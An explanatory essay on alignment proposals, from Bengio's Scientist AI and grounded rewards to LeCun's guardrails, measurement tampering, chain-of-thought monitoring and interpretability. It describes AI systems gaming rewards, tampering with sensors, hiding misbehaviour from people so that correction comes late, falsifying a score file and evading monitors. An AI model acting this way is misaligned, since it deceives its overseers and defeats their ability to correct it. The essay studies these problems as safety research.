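For example, the Flat Earth Society's website says that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward. The system would record as true that the society said this, but would give the claim itself a tiny probability because it conflicts with most of the other data. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a career advice nonprofit, Bengio said that many more people repeating the claim wouldn't change this if a shared false belief explained their statements better.

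The original proposal, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), predicts that people will be able to understand the system's explanations because the system, like scientists, favors compact theories.

### Two witnesses and a microphone

Suppose Anna's glass falls while she is out, and half the glasses that fall from this table break. Ben and Carla both say it broke. Each is right 70% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. A microphone registered a thud, and it can tell a crash from a thud 95% of the time.

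Bayes' rule is easiest to apply to odds, the probability that the glass broke divided by the probability that it didn't. Each piece of evidence multiplies the odds by

P(evidence | broke) / P(evidence | didn't break).

| Evidence | Multiplies the odds by | New odds | Probability that it broke |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | 1 | 50% |
| Ben says it broke | 0.7 / 0.3 = 2.33 | 2.33 | 70% |
| Carla says it broke | 0.7 / 0.3 = 2.33 | 5.44 | 84% |
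| The microphone registered a thud | 0.05 / 0.95 = 0.053 | 0.29 | 22% |

A model that imitated the witnesses would say that the glass broke. Bayes' rule makes it more likely that both witnesses are wrong.

The result depends heavily on hidden causes. If Carla only repeated what Ben told her, her statement adds nothing, and the probability that the glass broke falls from 22% to 11%. If the witnesses are independent but there is a 10% chance that the microphone is faulty and registers a thud whatever happens, the probability that the glass broke rises from 22% to 45%. This is because the probability of a thud becomes 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 = 0.145 if the glass broke and 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 = 0.955 if it didn't.

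The microphone works like a third witness with a better record. It is valuable because it is usually right and its errors don't depend on what Ben and Carla believe. It also shows that they were probably both wrong, so a system should trust them a little less next time. A few measurements can thus help a system make better use of a lot of testimony, including testimony about things nobody measured.

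This works only if a source's reliability carries over from one subject to another. Ben may be right about glasses and wrong about medicine. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) cites research that identifies this variation across subjects as a core limitation of giving each source a single rating. It also describes a study by Zhou and colleagues in which language models learned whom to trust from a record of past interactions. So ordinary models can already do some of this weighing, although another study found that their trust in a source also depends strongly on framing.

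### Who decides what counts as a fact?

Bengio told 80,000 Hours that the Scientist AI would use the same raw data as today's models, with measurements entered as sentences. His proposal therefore supports separating observation from testimony, but not replacing text with sensor data.

Bengio also pointed out that on most subjects people care about, such as psychology and history, testimony is usually all there is. The system would have to learn the difference between a claim and a fact on subjects where it has both, then apply that distinction where it has only claims. Bengio and colleagues treat its ability to do this as an assumption that experiments still have to test.

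A mistake in sorting the data could be serious, because the mathematics assumes that every recorded observation is true. Bengio and colleagues give "The Earth orbits the Sun" as an example of a verified fact, but elsewhere they say the system should treat scientific theories as claims. This theory is correct, but the example shows how easily developers could enter a conclusion as an observation, which the system then couldn't question. Recording "the microphone registered a thud" is safer than recording "the glass didn't break", because it allows for the microphone being faulty. Bengio and colleagues accept that sorting errors will occur, and recommend checking the data and having the system decline to answer when it is unsure.

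### What LawZero has built so far

LawZero claims that the design would be safe as well as accurate, because training never rewards a prediction for its effects on the world. Bengio and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions,

P(training produces a dangerous Predictor) ≤ *C* × *R*.

Here *R* is the largest share of dangerous Predictors among untrained ones with similar error, and *C* is the most that training can multiply this share. If *R* were one in a million and *C* were 100, the probability would be at most one in 10,000. But Bengio and colleagues say nobody can compute either number directly in practice. The proof also doesn't cover deliberate misuse or honest mistakes.

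So far, LawZero has published theory but no results from a trained Scientist AI. In late November 2026, LawZero's *Research* page listed the proposal, a non-technical overview and an experiment on whether existing language models detect changes to their internal activity. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) says the team has proposed experiments to test its assumptions.

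LawZero started in June 2025 with $40 million from donors, and in September 2026 Canada and Germany announced up to C$300 million in funding for it (LawZero, 2026). In July, LawZero (2026) also announced that Nvidia had donated computing resources for training and evaluating core components. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reports that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. They would first be used as a guardrail that estimates how likely another AI's action is to cause harm and blocks it if the risk is too high.

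Bengio told 80,000 Hours that the mathematical guarantees require training a model from scratch, which is expensive. A cheaper test would be to train an existing model further on the sorted data and measure whether it becomes more honest.

In a related experiment, *Epistemic Goggles* (2026) trained a language model on planted claims together with information about whether they were real. The model later mentioned where a claim came from in nearly all answers to questions about whether the claim was real, and never in answers to unrelated questions. Models can therefore learn whether a claim is real without repeating that information in every answer. But the researchers supplied this information, whereas the Scientist AI would have to work out for itself which claims are true.

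### Counting a bird's legs from memory

Even models that receive images sometimes answer from memory. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (Vo, Nguyen et al., 2025) tested five models on pictures of animals with an extra leg, such as three-legged birds and five-legged mammals. The models counted the legs correctly only 2.12% of the time, and 94.14% of their wrong answers were the usual number for that animal. They also did poorly on most of the other tasks, which included altered logos, flags and chess pieces.

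Relying on prior knowledge is sometimes reasonable. Suppose one bird picture in a million shows three legs, and the evidence in a blurry picture favours three legs over two by 1,000 to 1. Two legs are still 1,000 times more likely. A clear picture of three legs should provide much stronger evidence, so a model that still answers "two" gives the image too little weight. Vo and colleagues note that birds' thin legs may be harder to detect, which could explain why the models did slightly worse with birds than with mammals.

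These were 2025 models, and current ones may count legs much better. *CounterCount* (2026) continues to study how prior knowledge distorts models' counting. Newer models may have the same problem with other tasks, since Villar-Corrales and colleagues suspected that Gemini 4 Argon relied on memorised sounds to identify materials.

A network trained only on video could make the same mistake, because it would also see very few three-legged birds. If training hid a bird's legs and had the network predict them, two would nearly always be the right answer. Researchers could test whether language is responsible by examining the vision encoder separately. If the encoder's representation includes the third leg but the complete model answers "two", the model loses the information after the encoder. If the encoder leaves out the leg, the problem started before language was involved.

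### When an accurate sensor supports a false claim

Bengio and colleagues give the example of a Flat Earth claim that the Earth accelerates upward at 9.8 m/s². The accelerometer in a phone lying on a table will read about 9.8 m/s² upward, as it would if the claim were true. The standard explanation is that the table is holding the phone up against gravity, but the reading alone is consistent with both explanations.

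Measurements in different places would rule out a flat, accelerating Earth, but more phones on the table wouldn't. Gravity is about 0.5% stronger at the poles than at the equator, whereas a flat Earth that accelerated as a single rigid object would produce the same reading everywhere. Sensor data therefore corrects a false belief only if it includes observations that contradict the belief, and someone has to think of making them.

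Sensors can also break, and people or AI systems can tamper with them, which is especially tempting when the readings determine a reward.

### Knowing the truth and saying it

A model is truthful if its statements are true, and honest if they match what it internally represents as true. Better evidence could make an honest model more truthful, but it wouldn't make a dishonest model honest.

Bengio agreed with his interviewer at 80,000 Hours that current models probably represent what is true and then distort it in their answers. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, published in September 2026, he partly blames training that rewards human approval, because telling people what they want to hear often scores better than telling them the truth. Suppose Anna glues her broken glass back together and sends a model a photo, hoping to hear that it is safe to use. The model might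 detect a remaining crack and still tell her that the glass looks fine.

The Scientist AI is meant to avoid this problem because its training doesn't reward it for gaining approval. But Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the network could still hold beliefs it can't express in words, so people would have to look inside the network to find them.

*Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) argues that honesty depends on what a model can communicate, not on what it knows. It proves that a supervisor with limited resources who sees only a model's text can't distinguish an honest model from one that makes up plausible answers. It proposes that the system also output signals that the model can't control under standard training.

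A supervisor can also catch false answers by checking the world directly. If a robot says that there are six glasses in the cupboard, its text looks the same whether it counted them or made up the number, but the supervisor can open the door and count. Sensors that people control can help with such checks even if the model never learned from sensor data. This doesn't work for predictions about next year or claims that the supervisor has no way to measure.

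## Rewards taken from measurements of the world

Sensors let people check what an AI system tells them. Silver and Sutton want developers to go further and reward AI systems based on what the sensors measure.

When people rate a chatbot's advice, they usually judge it before anyone has followed it. Silver and Sutton call this prejudgement and contrast it with grounded rewards, which measure consequences. For example, an expert could score a cake recipe by reading it, or someone could bake the cake and report how it tastes. The taste report is grounded even though it comes from a person, because it measures the result of following the recipe. Other grounded signals include a user's resting heart rate, a student's exam results and the strength of a new material.

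A system that optimized only one such number would be of little use to people who wanted something else. Silver and Sutton therefore propose a network that selects and combines signals to suit each user's goal, and adjusts the combination when the user is dissatisfied.

### Two nested optimisations

Suppose Anna asks an assistant to make her fitter, and it receives this reward for each day:

reward = *a* × (thousands of steps) + *b* × (hours of sleep).

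Silver and Sutton's network could combine many more signals in more complicated ways, but two weights are enough to show how the scheme works. The inner optimisation keeps the weights fixed and searches for the best behaviour:

*B*(*a*, *b*) = the behaviour with the highest expected reward for weights *a* and *b*.

The outer optimisation changes the weights according to what Anna thinks of the result:

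choose *a* and *b* to maximise Anna's satisfaction with *B*(*a*, *b*).

| Plan | Recorded steps | Recorded sleep | Reward if *a* = 1, *b* = 1 | Reward if *a* = 1, *b* = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long walks before work | 15,000 | 6 hours | 21 | 39 |
| Shorter walks, earlier nights | 9,000 | 8 hours | 17 | 41 |

With equal weights, the assistant recommends long walks. Anna complains that she is exhausted, the outer optimisation raises *b* to 4, and the assistant switches to shorter walks. It can then learn from months of tracker readings without asking her about each one. The main attraction of the scheme is that a little human feedback directs a lot of learning from measurements.

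### The case for safety

Silver and Sutton expect two safety benefits besides the natural brake. First, a system that keeps learning can adapt to its surroundings. It could work around broken hardware, adjust to a pandemic, or notice that its behaviour is upsetting people and change it. Second, people can gradually correct a bad reward. Silver and Sutton use the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about an AI that uses up the Earth's resources to make paperclips. If signs of human concern changed the reward, the system would stop long before it used up those resources.

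They also admit that perfect alignment isn't guaranteed. Systems that pursue long-term goals on their own give people fewer chances to intervene, and may be harder to interpret if they stop thinking in human ways.

Adaptability alone doesn't make a system safer. A robot that can work around a broken motor might also work around its off switch, unless its reward distinguishes between the two. Most of the safety case therefore depends on whether people can specify the reward correctly, or fix it in time.

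### The tracker on the paint shaker

Steven Byrnes has worked for years on how to give AI safe motives. In *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (Byrnes, 2025), he agrees that powerful AI will probably learn mainly from experience, but he expects Silver and Sutton's scheme to produce systems that don't care whether people live or die.

He begins with reward gaming. An assistant could attach Anna's step tracker to a paint shaker. If the tracker recorded 200,000 steps and Anna slept for eight hours, the reward would be 208 with equal weights and 232 with the higher weight on sleep, far more than for either honest plan. The shaker also gets a higher reward than the shorter walks for any positive value of *a*, because it records more steps and the same amount of sleep. Setting *a* to zero would remove the incentive to use the shaker, but the assistant could then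 get a higher reward by drugging Anna so that she slept longer.

Byrnes argues that the outer optimisation can't rely on Anna to complain, because her feedback is also a measurement and a capable system could pressure or manipulate her into giving a good rating. He also argues that a clever method of choosing between combinations of signals doesn't help if every available combination rewards something dangerous.

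The conclusion depends on that "if", which Byrnes supports with examples and by challenging readers to write down a reward that he can't find a way to game. This is good evidence that the problem is hard, but it doesn't prove that every combination is dangerous. The danger also depends on what the system can do. An assistant that can only send messages can't take Anna's tracker, although it could suggest the paint shaker to her.

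### Goals that differ from the reward

Even a perfect reward might not produce the right goals. A system that plans ahead has to choose a plan before it receives the reward, so it relies on a learned estimate of how good each plan is. Training brings this estimate close to the true reward in situations the system has experienced, but the estimate can be badly wrong about a plan unlike anything the system has tried.

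Byrnes illustrates this with addictive drugs. The brain's reward system would respond strongly to them, yet many people avoid them because they don't want to become addicted. Some people with an addiction even take medicine that makes the drug less rewarding. This is good for them, but a developer who had carefully designed an AI system's reward would be alarmed if the system found a way to change it.

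Normally, the system acts, receives the true reward and corrects its estimate. But if it plans to copy itself to another computer or rewrite its reward, the correction comes too late.

### Planning around correction

Developers already deal with both problems by trial and error. In the boat-racing game Coast Runners, an AI-controlled boat earned points by going in circles while on fire instead of finishing the race. Developers who see this can switch the system off, reward it for following the course, and train it again. Byrnes expects this method to keep working for some time and to produce impressive, profitable systems.

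He expects it to fail once a system can predict the correction and plan around it. Suppose the paint shaker earns the assistant an extra 200 points a day. The assistant gains 200 points if it leaves the shaker in the kitchen, where Anna finds it after one day, and 6,000 if it hides it in the cellar, where she finds it after 30 days. To prefer the cellar, the assistant only has to predict that her correction would reduce its future reward and be able to hide the shaker, even if it doesn't dislike Anna or fear being switched off.

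This is a serious problem for Silver and Sutton's claim that people can correct a bad reward gradually, because people must notice what is wrong before they can correct it. Clumsy attempts at deception might warn developers early, but Byrnes worries that developers would train away the visible signs and conclude they had solved the problem.

Rewarding only short-term results is one way to reduce the danger. An assistant rewarded only for the next hour's results gains nothing from hiding a shaker for a month. Some of Silver's former colleagues at Google DeepMind have studied a method that discourages long-term plans people don't understand. Byrnes thinks it is too limiting, because long-term planning is one of the abilities Silver and Sutton want most. He believes a safe reward probably exists, but that nobody yet has a convincing proposal for one.

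### Do text-trained models inherit human decency?

Byrnes is less worried about today's language models because they learn to imitate people. A model trained to predict the next word learns directly to produce text like the text it observes. Since most people care about others to some extent, a model that imitates them tends to behave as if it cared too.

If a system that learns from rewards watches Ahmed wait in a queue for ice cream, it learns that queuing is a way to get ice cream, but not to value queuing or to care about the other people waiting. Even if it understands their feelings perfectly, it will use that knowledge only to get more reward.

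If this is right, moving from imitation to grounded rewards would remove an important safeguard. But imitation also teaches bad behaviour, because people write about cruelty and deception as well as kindness. Betley and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant gave users code with security flaws and didn't mention them. The trained model then gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time to selected questions unrelated to code, and sometimes said that AI should enslave people. The effect disappeared when the users in the examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class, so the apparent intention behind the code mattered more than the code itself.

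This experiment shows that learning from text does not guarantee good behaviour. It is weaker evidence against Byrnes's claim about what normally happens, because the researchers deliberately chose harmful examples. It also supports his account of the mechanism, since the model took on the character that the text implied.

In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (artificial superintelligence), Byrnes (2026) claims that language models owe almost all their abilities to imitation. A commenter raised a more difficult objection to this. Reinforcement learning makes up a growing share of the models' training, the commenter argued, and a model that starts by imitating people might keep human-like goals as it learns from rewards. Byrnes expects this human influence to fade as a system makes discoveries far beyond its training data, because it would have to keep selecting ideas by their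 results. Neither side has an experiment that settles this.

The argument also doesn't cleanly separate text from sensor data. π0.5 learned to move mainly by imitating human operators, while AlphaProof learned largely from rewards without any physical sensors. On Byrnes's account, AlphaProof's training is therefore closer to the dangerous kind than π0.5's is. But imitating someone who puts away dishes teaches a robot how to hold a plate and probably very little about honesty, so a robot trained only on recordings of such tasks might lack both dangerous ambitions and decency.

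### LeCun's guardrails

LeCun wants to avoid most reinforcement learning. He would instead have systems plan with a world model by choosing the actions with the lowest predicted cost, as the robot version of V-JEPA 2 does. He would use reinforcement learning only when a plan doesn't produce the predicted outcome, to correct the world model or the system's estimates of future cost.

Safety comes from what he calls guardrail objectives, which add a cost whenever a predicted situation is dangerous:

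total cost = task cost of the final state + sum of the guardrail costs of all predicted states.

LeCun defines guardrails as immutable, so training can't weaken them. According to Crest Africa, his examples range from "don't run people over" to submission to humans and empathy. Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* reports that he expects such systems to be safe by construction and compares the risk to that of flying.

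Suppose a robot has to carry a glass across Anna's kitchen while a child plays there. The task cost is one point per second, and the guardrail cost is 100 points times the probability of hitting the child.

| Route | Time | Predicted risk of collision | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past the child | 5 seconds | 10% | 15 |
| Around the table | 9 seconds | 0% | 9 |
| Past the child, with the risk underestimated | 5 seconds | 1% | 6 |

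The guardrail depends on the robot predicting the risk of a collision correctly, so it fails if the world model underestimates that risk at 1%. LeCun also allows for planning based on the worst plausible outcome. The route past the child would then get a penalty of 105 points, even if a collision was unlikely. But this helps only if the world model includes a collision among the plausible outcomes.

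Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* explains that the full design divides the cost into two parts. A hard-wired intrinsic cost measures immediate problems, such as damage to the robot or a broken rule, and a trainable critic predicts future intrinsic costs. For example, the intrinsic cost might rise when a gripper overheats, and the critic would learn to predict that rise when the gripper approaches a hot stove.

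LeCun's solution conflicts with Silver and Sutton's. He fixes the intrinsic cost so that it can't be tampered with or drift towards something harmful, but this would also preserve any mistake in its design. They keep the reward adjustable so that people can correct it.

*LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (Byrnes, 2023) argues that some of LeCun's proposed cost terms would be mistakes. LeCun's list includes hunger, meaning low energy reserves. A robot with the goal of keeping its battery charged has a reason to make sure nobody can stop it from charging. Removing hunger from the list wouldn't solve the problem, because almost any goal is easier to achieve with more power and resources.

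Kindness is harder to build in, because no instrument directly measures whether a person is happy. Byrnes guesses that developers would train a network on videos labelled by people to recognise joy and pain, then freeze it as part of the intrinsic cost. The frozen network could misjudge scenes unlike those in the labelled videos, and the critic could misjudge plans unlike those the system has tried. For example, the system might discover that videos with a strange texture get an extremely high joy score, and spend its time making them.

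Planning makes such errors more dangerous because the planner searches for low costs, whether they are real or not. Suppose the critic makes one harmful plan in 1,000 look like the best available. A system that picked a plan at random would choose such a plan 0.1% of the time. If it compared 8,000 independent plans, about as many movements as V-JEPA 2 tries before each action, the chance of finding at least one would be

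1 − 0.999⁸⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99.97%.

Replacing reinforcement learning with planning therefore doesn't prevent gaming. The comparison with flying is also too optimistic, because an aircraft doesn't search for conditions in which its instruments give the wrong reading.

Byrnes admits that he had to fill in details that LeCun's paper left vague. *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form* suggests changes to the architecture that might address his objections. LeCun's approach is much more convincing for dangers that sensors can measure well, such as a robot arm moving too close to a person, than for empathy or submission to humans.

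### A reward reads the instrument

In all these proposals, the reward depends on what an instrument records, which may differ from what happened. A camera pointed at a photograph of an intact glass produces much the same image as one pointed at the glass itself.

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a general version of this problem. In its example, an AI protects a diamond by operating the SmartVault, a building with many sensors and machines. The AI predicts what the cameras will show after different action sequences, and a planner selects a sequence that ends with the diamond still in view. But some sequences let a thief take the diamond and make the cameras show it anyway.

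The AI's internal model may include the fact that someone has tampered with the camera, since it needs this to predict the picture. Christiano and colleagues ask how to train the AI to report what it knows. People can only reward answers they can check, so their rewards may not distinguish a system that reports whether the diamond is there from one that reports whether a person watching the cameras would think so.

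| Situation | Reports the truth | Reports what a viewer would think |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond present, cameras working | "Present" | "Present" |
| Diamond stolen, cameras working | "Stolen" | "Stolen" |
| Diamond stolen, cameras faked | "Stolen" | "Present" |

If the training examples include only working cameras, both systems get a perfect score. If the examples also include faked pictures that people believe and label "present", training favours the wrong system. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) describes the core difficulty as learning to translate between an AI's model of the world and a person's.

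Adding sensors protects against accidental failures, but much less against deliberate tampering. If three cameras each fail 1% of the time and their failures are independent, all three fail together one time in a million. But an AI that benefits from fooling the cameras can make them fail together. Developers could keep one sensor out of the reward and use it only for checks, though once its readings influence training, training can reward the AI for fooling that sensor too.

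### Catching the missing diamond

Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023) studied this problem experimentally in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*. They define measurement tampering as manipulating several measurements to create the appearance of a good result. One of their four datasets consists of short Python programs in which a list represents a vault that initially contains a diamond. A "protector" and a "robber" then change the list, and three measurements check for an object as shiny as a diamond, an object as hard as a diamond, and the word "Diamond" in the vault's description.

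In one example, the robber takes the diamond and leaves a rock that is just as hard. The protector has already changed the program to always report a high shine and describe the vault as containing a diamond. All three measurements are positive even though the diamond is gone.

The researchers gave a language model 5,000 trusted examples, in which the measurements were always right, and 20,000 untrusted ones, in which they could be wrong. The model didn't receive the true answers for the untrusted examples. All three measurements were positive in half of these, but the diamond was present in only 40% of the untrusted examples and missing in the other 10%. If a system were rewarded whenever all three were positive, one in five of its rewards would therefore be for a missing diamond.

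Roger and colleagues scored each detection method by the probability that it would rate a randomly chosen real success above a randomly chosen fake one. A method that used only the three measurements would score 50%, the same as guessing, because all three are positive in both cases. Their new methods beat simple alternatives on most datasets but fell short of the best possible performance. A model trained on the true answers found the diamond easily, so the main obstacle was the lack of reliable labels. Developers would have the same problem if they couldn't tell when an AI had tampered with its sensors.

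The experiment is limited because the researchers wrote the tampering themselves instead of training an AI to do it, and all the data was text. For another dataset, GPT-4 wrote stories in which an AI with a profit target sometimes faked a bank's website to fool an auditor. This tests whether a model can recognise deception in a story, but a real camera might provide different clues.

Other attempts to solve the problem have produced ideas but no general solution. ARC offered prizes of $5,000 to $50,000 for strategies, received 30 proposals from 25 people in its first round, and awarded $70,000 to eight of them. It also gave counterexamples that it thought would break each of several approaches other researchers had suggested. In 2022, Christiano proposed looking for unusual causes inside the network. If a network normally predicts a picture of the diamond because the diamond is there, a prediction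 with a different internal cause could trigger an alarm. Methods like this depend on how well people can read a network's internal states. EleutherAI's *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* describes a project on the same problem and notes that most attempts to extract information from models involve some variation on asking them.

### Can developers train cheating away?

In his reply to Silver and Sutton, Byrnes wrote that language models were already behaving a little more ruthlessly as developers trained them more with rewards. He still expected companies to fix the simpler cases. In the discussion below the reply, he suggested that the dishonesty of OpenAI's o3 model was a minor training problem that companies would soon correct without new ideas.

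This fits Byrnes's main argument, because he expects trial and error to work until a system can plan around it. Making today's models honest therefore wouldn't settle the question. Like Silver and Sutton, he is thinking of future systems that rely much more on reinforcement learning than o3 did.

Even rare cheating matters if people use an agent often. If each run has an independent 1% chance of cheating, the chance of at least one case in 100 runs is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

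A low measured rate of cheating may also be an underestimate, because testers will count a run as honest if the agent cheats in a way they don't recognise.

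## Can people read what a sensor-trained model represents?

Cheating is easier to recognise if people can see how a system chose its actions. People can partly see this with language models, which write out much of their reasoning. If a robot controlled by a language model chipped Anna's glass and put it at the back of the cupboard, its chain of thought might include "she won't notice it there". The robot version of V-JEPA 2 has no chain of thought, so its log would contain only movements, predicted representations and their distances from the goal, all recorded as numbers.

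The main reason to expect sensor-trained models to be harder to oversee is that people have difficulty reading what they represent. *Probing the Latent World* (2026) argues that this problem follows from the design of a JEPA, which has no component that turns its predictions back into pixels for people to inspect.

### Monitoring the chain of thought

A chain-of-thought monitor is an automated system that reads a model's reasoning and flags anything suspicious. Developers can then block the model's action, replace it with a safer one or review it. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons why monitoring can work.

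One reason is that hard tasks require written reasoning. Nearly all leading models are transformers, in which information moves only from earlier layers to later ones while the model produces a token. If a calculation needs more steps in a row than the layers can perform, the model has to write down an intermediate result and read it back. The other reason is that models often write out their reasoning even when they don't need to. Some models wrote "Let's hack" before exploiting flaws in their reward.

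The reasoning is readable mainly because models learned to write from human text. Korbak and colleagues list four developments that could change this:

- More reinforcement learning could make the reasoning drift away from ordinary English, because it rewards correct results however the model reaches them.
- Developers could train the reasoning itself to be shorter or look harmless, which might make it a less faithful record of how the model decides.
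- Training on final answers could change the reasoning indirectly, because the same parameters produce both.
- New designs could reason in internal vectors instead of words.

A planner like V-JEPA 2 reasons in vectors, the last of these developments, but not because it learns from sensor data. Text-trained models can also reason in vectors, and a model that learns from cameras can still write. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) warns that a shift to reasoning in vectors would make monitoring of written reasoning collapse, and calls for letting qualified outsiders check whether a model still needs its written reasoning. Silver and Sutton's grounded rewards raise the first concern instead, and they do so whether the reward comes from a camera or a proof checker.

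### What the written reasoning leaves out

Sensor-trained models have less to lose if written reasoning is already incomplete. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, tested this on tasks such as medical diagnosis. They removed one fact about a patient and measured how much less often the model gave the correct diagnosis. For example, if it was right 50% of the time with the fact and 40% without it, the fact influenced at least

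(0.50 − 0.40) / 0.50 = 20%

of the correct answers. A complete chain of thought should mention that influence at least as often.

In one difficult task, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct answers and a clinical attribute at least 24%, but the models' written reasoning almost never showed this. In these cases, the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the correct diagnosis without written reasoning, so the reasoning wasn't just a justification for an answer already reached. Bürger and colleagues suggest that a model may need to write out one part of a problem, such as converting laboratory values, but still take the patient's sex into account without writing anything about it. They expect monitoring to work better for misbehaviour that takes many consecutive steps of reasoning.

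Training can make the record worse, but it can also repair some of the damage. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) trained one model to cheat on programming tasks while hiding this from a monitor. The monitor then caught only 1.4% of the cheating. After further training that rewarded reasoning for being informative about the output, it caught 37.4%, with false alarms in 3.9% of honest cases.

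### The Jacobian lens

Researchers can also look for words inside the network. The Jacobian lens, which Anthropic introduced in July 2026, finds the concepts that a model is ready to put into words, even if it never does. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes the method:

1. Choose a layer and call its list of numbers *h*. Calculate how a small change in *h* would change the numbers in the final layer, at the current token and all later ones.
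2. Average these effects over a thousand varied prompts. The result is a table of numbers, *J*, called the average Jacobian.
3. Multiply *J* by *h* to estimate what the final layer would contain.
4. Use the model's own output weights to turn this estimate into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and list the tokens with the highest scores.

If *J* turns *h* into (2, 3), and the output weights are (1, 1) for "glass" and (1, 0) for "cup", then "glass" scores 5 and "cup" scores 2. Averaging over many prompts separates what the model could output about a concept in general from what it happens to output in one sentence.

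To test whether the model uses these concepts, Anthropic's researchers then gave Claude the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 such questions, swaps produced the expected answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. These are good results for such a simple edit, and they show that the model uses the pattern to work out its answer.

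The lens can reveal things that no physical instrument could measure. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) reports a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 was supposed to improve a system's performance score but falsified the score file instead. As the model typed the false values, the word "manipulation" appeared in the lens.

However, the patterns that the lens identifies never account for more than 10% of the variation in the model's internal activity, and some skills work without them. When researchers replaced the "Spanish" pattern with the "French" one while Claude was reading a Spanish passage, it named the language as French but continued the passage in fluent Spanish. Gripping a glass may be more like continuing a passage than naming its language. If so, the lens would miss much of the activity behind a robot's actions, even if the robot's model had a vocabulary.

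### What happens without a vocabulary

The lens gets its words from step 4. A JEPA trained only on video has no output weights for "glass" or "cup", so a researcher who followed the same steps would be left with the numbers (2, 3) but no words for them.

*JLD* (2026) applies a version of the lens to a vision encoder, using 100 unlabelled images to find the changes in an early layer that most affect the encoder's output. Researchers can use this method to identify which internal patterns matter, but it doesn't provide names for them.

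Researchers may be able to borrow the names from a language model. Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, calculated lens patterns for a text-trained model and looked for a rotation to align them with those of other models. In one test, they rotated the difference between the "elephant" and "dog" patterns into a vision-language model and added it to the representation of a photograph of a dog. The model then answered that the picture showed an elephant.

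Murphy and Brostow also tested 19 image classifiers that had never received text. They fitted the rotation using nearly 600 category names and tested it on 120 other categories. A rotated word typically raised the score of the right category above almost all others. This suggests that a partial dictionary can be extended to new concepts. But people had sorted the classifiers' training images into 1,000 named categories, which supplied the dictionary. A JEPA trained on raw video has no such categories, so researchers would have to label some examples or match the two models without labels. Balestriero and LeCun used the second approach on JEPAs trained on text and images, but tested it only on broad categories.

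### Checking a representation with a ruler

This comparison of words leaves out an advantage of sensor-trained models, which is that people can use measurements to check some claims about what these models represent. If a researcher claims that part of a representation stands for the height of a glass, anyone can measure the height and compare, whereas people have to judge whether a label such as "manipulation" from the lens is right. *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) chooses its features in advance so that it can check its readings against known values.

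People may also have less to interpret in a planner that uses a world model. They give V-JEPA 2 its goal as a picture, so they don't have to work out what the goal is. If they could translate its predictions into positions, they could check before the robot moves whether the plan would carry a glass past a child. LeCun's guardrail objectives would need a similar translation to detect dangerous situations. Supplying the goal helps less if the system also learns its own estimates of future cost, as in LeCun's full design, because part of its goal is then inside a network.

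All of this depends on the physical variables being recoverable from the representation. Klindt and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, they are.

### Why distortion lowers correlation

The theorem concerns LeJEPA, a training method that uses the SIGReg penalty to prevent collapse. Let *z* be the true variables in a scene, such as a glass's horizontal position and its height, each scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. A camera turns *z* into pixels, and the network turns the pixels into a representation *h*(*z*). The main assumptions are:

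- The variables are independent of each other, and so are their changes.
- Their distribution stays the same over time.
- Each variable follows a bell curve.
- Each new value is *z*′ = *ρz* + √(1 − *ρ*²) × *η*, where *η* is random noise that also follows a bell curve.

The number *ρ*, which lies between 0 and 1, is the correlation between a variable's old and new values. If *ρ* is 0.9 and the glass is one unit to the right of its average position, its next position will be 0.9 units to the right of that average, plus or minus some noise.

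Training minimises the average of

‖*h*(*z*′) − *h*(*z*)‖²,

while requiring the numbers in the representation to follow independent bell curves with a variance of 1. Because the variance is fixed, the average squared difference for each number equals 2 minus twice the correlation between its old and new values. Minimising the difference therefore means maximising the correlation.

The network could still distort the true variables, for instance by representing the square of the height. To rule this out, Klindt and colleagues split each number in the representation into a linear part, a quadratic part, a cubic part and so on, whose shares of the variance are *w*₁, *w*₂, *w*₃ and so on. The linear part has a correlation of *ρ* from one observation to the next, the quadratic part *ρ*² and the cubic part *ρ*³. The total correlation is therefore

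*w*₁*ρ* + *w*₂*ρ*² + *w*₃*ρ*³ + … ≤ *ρ*,

because the shares add up to 1 and the higher powers of *ρ* are smaller than *ρ* itself. With *ρ* = 0.9, the correlations are:

| Representation | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Entirely linear | 0.900 |
| 80% linear, 20% quadratic | 0.882 |
| Entirely quadratic | 0.810 |

Any distortion lowers the correlation, so the best representation is linear. Its numbers must also be uncorrelated and have a variance of 1, and the only linear representations that satisfy this are rotations of the true variables, possibly with a reflection.

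A rotation still mixes the variables. If it is 30 degrees, the first number in the representation might be 0.87 times the position of a glass minus 0.5 times its height. People can undo the rotation by measuring the glass's actual position and height for some of the photographs. In the ideal case, two suitable photographs would be enough for two variables, and 100 variables would require 100 photographs. People could then read the position and height of the glass from every new image, and measure a few more glasses to check the result.

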